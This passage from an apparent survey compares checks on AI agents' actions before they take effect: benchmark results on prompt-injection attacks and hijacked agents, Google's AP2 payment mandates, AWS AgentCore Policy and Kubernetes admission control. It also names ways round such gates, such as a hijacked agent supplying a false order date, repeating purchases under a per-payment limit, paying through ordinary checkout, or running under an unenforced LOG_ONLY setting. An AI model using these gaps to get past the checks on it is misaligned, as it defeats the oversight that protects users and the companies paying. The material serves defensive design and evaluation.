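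A single-run comparison with GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks suggests that most of JevAct's benefit came from ordinary code. The agent solved 50 per cent of tasks without JevAct, 68 per cent with the code alone, 57.1 per cent with Kev's questions alone, and 72 per cent with both. Sending back every proposed change once, without checking it, left the score at 50 per cent. But for gpt-oss-120b, doing this helped as much as the full system, so part of the apparent benefit of checking can come from giving the agent another try.

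In a separate test on 260 changes proposed in airline conversations, Kev flagged 32 of the 101 incorrect changes and 2 of the 159 correct ones. As a certifier, it would have blocked few correct changes but passed about two-thirds of the incorrect ones. Better judgement alone would not fix this, because 42 of the incorrect changes failed none of the questions. They complied with the airline's policy but were not what the customer needed.

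### Can the results be compared?

The headline figures come from tests that differ in at least four ways.

| Test | Who wrote the rules | How far they were fitted | Did attackers adapt? | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model for each task, plus a few general rules from the researchers | The general rules name AgentDojo's harmless tools | In a separate test | The agent gets an error message and carries on |
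| PACE-P | The researchers, with permissions derived from each request | Development tests, then frozen | In 30 cases | The software may restore or repair the call |
| Temporal-logic rules | The researchers | Fixed in advance, then corrected once | Only by tampering with the history | No agent was running |
| JevAct | Claude Opus 4.6, from the benchmark's own policy | Tuned on development runs, with the telecom checklist revised after a review of results | No attackers | The agent can revise up to twice |

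Who writes the rules can matter as much as the gate. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent's automatically written rules let 3.9 per cent of attacks succeed, while rules the researchers wrote by hand let none succeed. But the researchers already knew which attacks the benchmark contained, an advantage that a company writing rules for its own systems lacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantee depends on hand-written policies being correct and complete.

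Fitting a gate to a benchmark is legitimate, since every company has to fit its rules to its own work, but a score on familiar tasks overestimates performance on new ones. JevAct switched off the check on giving up for the airline tasks because it had flagged 26 per cent of hand-offs in conversations the agent had otherwise handled correctly. A company would find such problems only after they had affected its customers.

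Fixed attacks are a weak test, because a defence can stop a known attack without stopping a slightly different one. *AutoDojo* (2026) therefore generates new attacks. These raised the attacks' success rate only from 1.3 to 2.8 per cent against one defence built into the software around an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This result is encouraging for gates whose rules don't depend on an attack's wording.

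*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests the gate by inserting the harmful call directly, as if the attacker already controlled the agent, so the result does not depend on how the attack is worded. This is the fairest test of a gate because the gate gets no credit when the agent happens to resist the attack. In 14 cases, the gate could not distinguish the attack from the user's task because both required the same type of action. Enforcement also reduced utility by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

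Allowing another attempt after a rejection mainly affects usefulness. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) compares a gate that only blocks actions with one that rebuilds rejected actions from trusted information. Both can be equally secure, but the second completes substantially more tasks. On AgentDojo, the rebuilding gate safely completed 1,607 of 2,240 attacked tasks, and no attack succeeded. However, a rebuilt action needs its own certificate, and PACE-P can skip that step.

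None of these benchmarks checks whether a certificate's evidence supports the action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 benchmarks and datasets in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and found none that evaluates the complete chain of records behind an agent's actions. A gate that approved the right payment based on the wrong invoice would therefore still count as a success on AgentDojo.

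## Where are such gates used today?

Several systems now check an agent's actions before they take effect, but none of those described here follows the whole pattern. Payment schemes come closest, with a user signing limits and other companies checking each purchase against them. Cloud platforms sell gates that apply written rules to an agent's tool calls. Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines, has long rejected changes that fail a check.

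| Question | Agent Payments Protocol | AWS's AgentCore Policy | Kubernetes admission control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | A shopping agent | Any agent that calls tools through the gateway | A person or program that wants to change the system |
| Who certifies? | The user sets limits, and the user's wallet and the merchant check them | A rule engine | A series of checks in the central server |
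| What do they check? | One purchase | One tool call | One change |
| Can the action happen without it? | Yes, through an ordinary checkout | Yes, by another route or in a log-only mode | Not through the central server, unless the operator has made an exception |
| Status in late 2026 | Pre-release | On general sale since March | In wide use for years |

The classifiers that approve coding agents' actions, described earlier, probably reach more people than either the payment schemes or the cloud gates.

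### What a shopper signs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, the company has since given the protocol to the alliance, an industry body known for passkeys, and released version 0.2, which lets an agent buy things while its user is away.

AP2 uses signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that process the payment and to the credential provider, the wallet or other service that supplies the user's card details. A "closed" mandate is for one exact purchase, while an "open" mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent will choose later.

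AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not a language model, to run the screen where the user approves a mandate and to perform every check of a mandate. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, this is because it is infeasible to prevent attackers from planting instructions in what an agent reads, so the protocol treats every agent as a possible attacker.

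### One purchase while the user is away

The sample purchase in the documentation is a pair of limited-edition trainers:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One allows a single pair of these trainers from one named shop. The other allows a payment of up to 200 dollars to that shop, and contains a fingerprint of the first so that nobody can use it for a different order. Both expire after an hour, and both contain the agent's public key so that no other program can use them.
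2. The user reads the mandates on the approval screen and confirms them, for example with a face scan. The software behind the screen signs them, and the user leaves.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the resulting order for one pair at 199 dollars.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates, both tied to this order by its fingerprint.
5. The credential provider checks the signatures, the payee and the amount. Since 199 is less than 200, it issues a payment token for this purchase. It may also send the payment mandate to the card network, which then has to make the same checks.
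6. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandates. The shop confirms that the fingerprint matches its latest version of the order and that the mandate allows this item, quantity and shop.
7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

If the user had stayed, they would have seen the finished order and approved the closed mandates directly, so nobody would have had to check the purchase against a set of limits.

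The agent's signature in step 4 only shows which agent is proposing the purchase, so it isn't the self-approval that Liu Yanglet and colleagues rule out. The authority to buy comes from the limits the user approved, which other companies check. The payment token is the nearest thing to a certificate, because the credential provider issues it only after a check and only for one purchase.

In the sample, the key that signs the open mandates belongs to the company that supplies the agent. AP2 permits this as long as the agent itself can't use the key, but merchants then have to decide which agent suppliers to trust. Alternatively, the user can sign with a credential from a separate issuer, which works with any agent.

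### What the limits can express

Version 0.2 defines only two kinds of limit on the goods: which merchants the agent may use, and which items it may buy and in what quantity. The items can include alternatives, such as a red or a blue pair of shoes. In a harder example from the documentation, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than 1,000 dollars. Software can check the price, but "close to the main stage" would have to become a list of acceptable tickets before the user approves the mandate. Developers may define new kinds of limit, and a company that receives one it doesn't recognise must treat the check as failed. It can then ask for the user to come back and approve the exact purchase.

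AP2 protects less well against repeated purchases. The limit of 200 dollars applies to each payment, so an agent that signed closed mandates for two orders of 199 dollars could spend 398. AP2 forbids this, but it relies mainly on the software around the agent, which must not sign a second order until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject the second order but don't have to. In He and Yu's broker, by contrast, the executor itself makes sure that each certificate works only once.

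For regular purchases, a mandate can include a total budget. Whoever checks it has to keep a running total, as the invoice certifier does.

### Paying without a mandate

Within the protocol, the credential provider must receive a valid payment mandate before it releases a token, and the merchant must receive a checkout mandate before it completes the order. But cards also work outside the protocol. A merchant that doesn't support mandates can return an error, and the purchase can then go through an ordinary checkout. If the agent has the card number, or controls a browser that is logged in to the shop, it can complete that checkout itself, which leaves the user no better protected than PocketOS was.

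A mandate also can't ensure that an agent chooses well. A television can fall within the mandate's price limit, come from an approved shop and still lack a feature the customer needs. In November 2026, Visa published a test in which 22 models shopped for customers who did not state all their needs at the start. The models failed 42.8 per cent of the runs, and 54 per cent of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. So in about 23 per cent of all runs, the model bought something unsuitable or bought without finding out enough to justify the purchase. The test didn't cover checkout or payment, so it doesn't show how well mandates work.

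### How far the card networks have got

Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in April that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group now developing AP2. The group is also working on Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google for a shared, tamper-proof record of what a user authorised an agent to do. Liu Yanglet and colleagues mention that American Express has introduced payment credentials for verified agents. Verifying an agent does not by itself show that a particular purchase is within the user's limits.

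Companies in Visa's Agentic Ready programme test how to recognise, authenticate and process agents' purchases. According to Visa (2026), more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets had joined by mid-November, along with over 140 merchants, payment companies and other businesses. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that nearly 50 AI partners were in production, and Visa expected that number to double in the coming months.

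These figures count companies, not purchases. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported in late October that agents were still making few purchases. There seem to be no public figures for how many purchases agents make or how many of those carry a signed mandate.

Merchants also have several competing standards to choose from, and PYMNTS expects no single winner (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Until they succeed, agents may often present mandates that merchants can't check.

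### AWS's gate for tool calls

AWS made AgentCore Policy, its gate for agents, generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The agent reaches its tools through a gateway, and a rule engine outside the agent's code checks every call that passes through the gateway. Companies write the rules in Cedar, a language for access policies, or in plain English, which a language model translates into Cedar.

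For each call, the engine receives the user's identity, the name of the tool, the arguments and the gateway. In an example from AWS, an agent acting for a user asks to refund $450 on order 12345. Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, and a single prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The gateway also hides from the model any tools that the rules would always refuse.

Cedar's main advantage over ordinary program code is that software can analyse its rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop that bans bulk discounts on limited editions, and then adds a condition that limits the ban to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 units that used to fail now passes, even though the longer rule looks stricter. The analysis tool turns both versions into formulas, compares them, and reports that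 the new one is more permissive. It can also find rules that contradict each other or can never apply. This catches some of the mistakes that would otherwise lead a gate to enforce the wrong rule, although the tool can't determine which rule the shop wanted.

Another of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order. The rule takes the order date from the tool call's arguments, which the model writes. A hijacked agent could therefore get the call past the gate with a false date, unless the refund tool looks up the real one. Rules about a customer's membership level don't have this weakness, because the level comes from a signed token that the model can't alter.

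Cedar also keeps no record of earlier calls. This makes its decisions fast and predictable, but it means a rule can't add up payments. To enforce a daily limit for each supplier, a company would have to keep the total in its own software, then either supply it to Cedar in a form the agent can't change or check it in the payment tool.

In June 2026, AWS added classifiers that detect planted instructions and sensitive data (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). In a sample rule, the engine refuses a call if a classifier's confidence score for violent text is above 70 per cent. A rule written this way can only add refusals, so a classifier error can't cause the engine to approve a call that the exact rules forbid.

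### A gate that only takes notes

The engine can also run in a mode called LOG_ONLY, in which it records its decisions without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends testing a new rule this way for days or weeks and counting how many real calls it would have blocked. A company can apply the mode to one rule while still enforcing the others, but if it applies the mode to the whole engine, no rule can block a call.

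Enforcement is the default in the main documentation, but in AWS's experimental library for setting up gateways from code, the default is LOG_ONLY. If a company used the library and never changed the setting, its log would contain refusals, but the agent would still have carried out the refused actions.

Even a gateway that enforces its rules checks only the calls that pass through it. There seem to be no public figures on how many companies use AgentCore Policy, or how many of them enforce their rules.

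### Kubernetes admission control

In Kubernetes, people and programs normally make changes through a central server. The server first checks who is making the request and whether they may make this type of change. It then puts the full definition of the change through a series of checks called admission controllers. If any of them rejects the change, the server doesn't store it, so it doesn't take effect. A company can use this to block any program set to run with administrator rights on its host machine, whoever submits it.

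Admission controllers come closer than most agent gates to meeting Anderson's requirement that every request be checked, because the server that runs them also controls the stored configuration. But they check changes and not reads, so they won't stop an agent from reading a password it has permission to see. If a company lets an outside program make the decision, it also has to choose whether the server refuses the change (failing closed) or allows it when that program doesn't respond.

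In Kubernetes and AWS's gateway, the component that blocks or passes the request gets the decision directly, so neither system needs a portable certificate. AP2 needs signed documents because the wallet, the merchant and the payment processor may be separate companies, and each has to verify what the user approved.

### What public bodies ask for

None of the official documents described here requires a certificate for each action. Most call for narrow permissions, clear identities and good records.

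Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and afterwards published ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is that every agent should have a verifiable identity, with credentials that cover only specified uses, expire after a set time and can't be transferred between agents. AP2's open mandates meet much of this description, since they set limits, can expire within an hour and work only with one agent's key. Another principle is that people should review high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. The group comes closest to certification in its list of example practices, which includes fresh authorisation for each action an agent takes through another system's interface. The group describes its findings as exploratory, and they are not binding.

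Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, asks developers to limit the tools available to each agent. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for agents in 2026. A related project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence examines how identification, authentication and authorisation should work for agents. So far, the two NIST efforts are preparing for standards and have not set rules.

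China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends that companies give agents only the permissions a task needs and never administrator rights. The country's internet regulator has called for a central register where people can look up an agent's developer, declared abilities and compliance certificates. These certificates apply to the agent rather than to each action it takes.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its record-keeping article requires only that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically. A company could satisfy that article by recording every payment an agent made, even if nobody had checked the payments beforehand.
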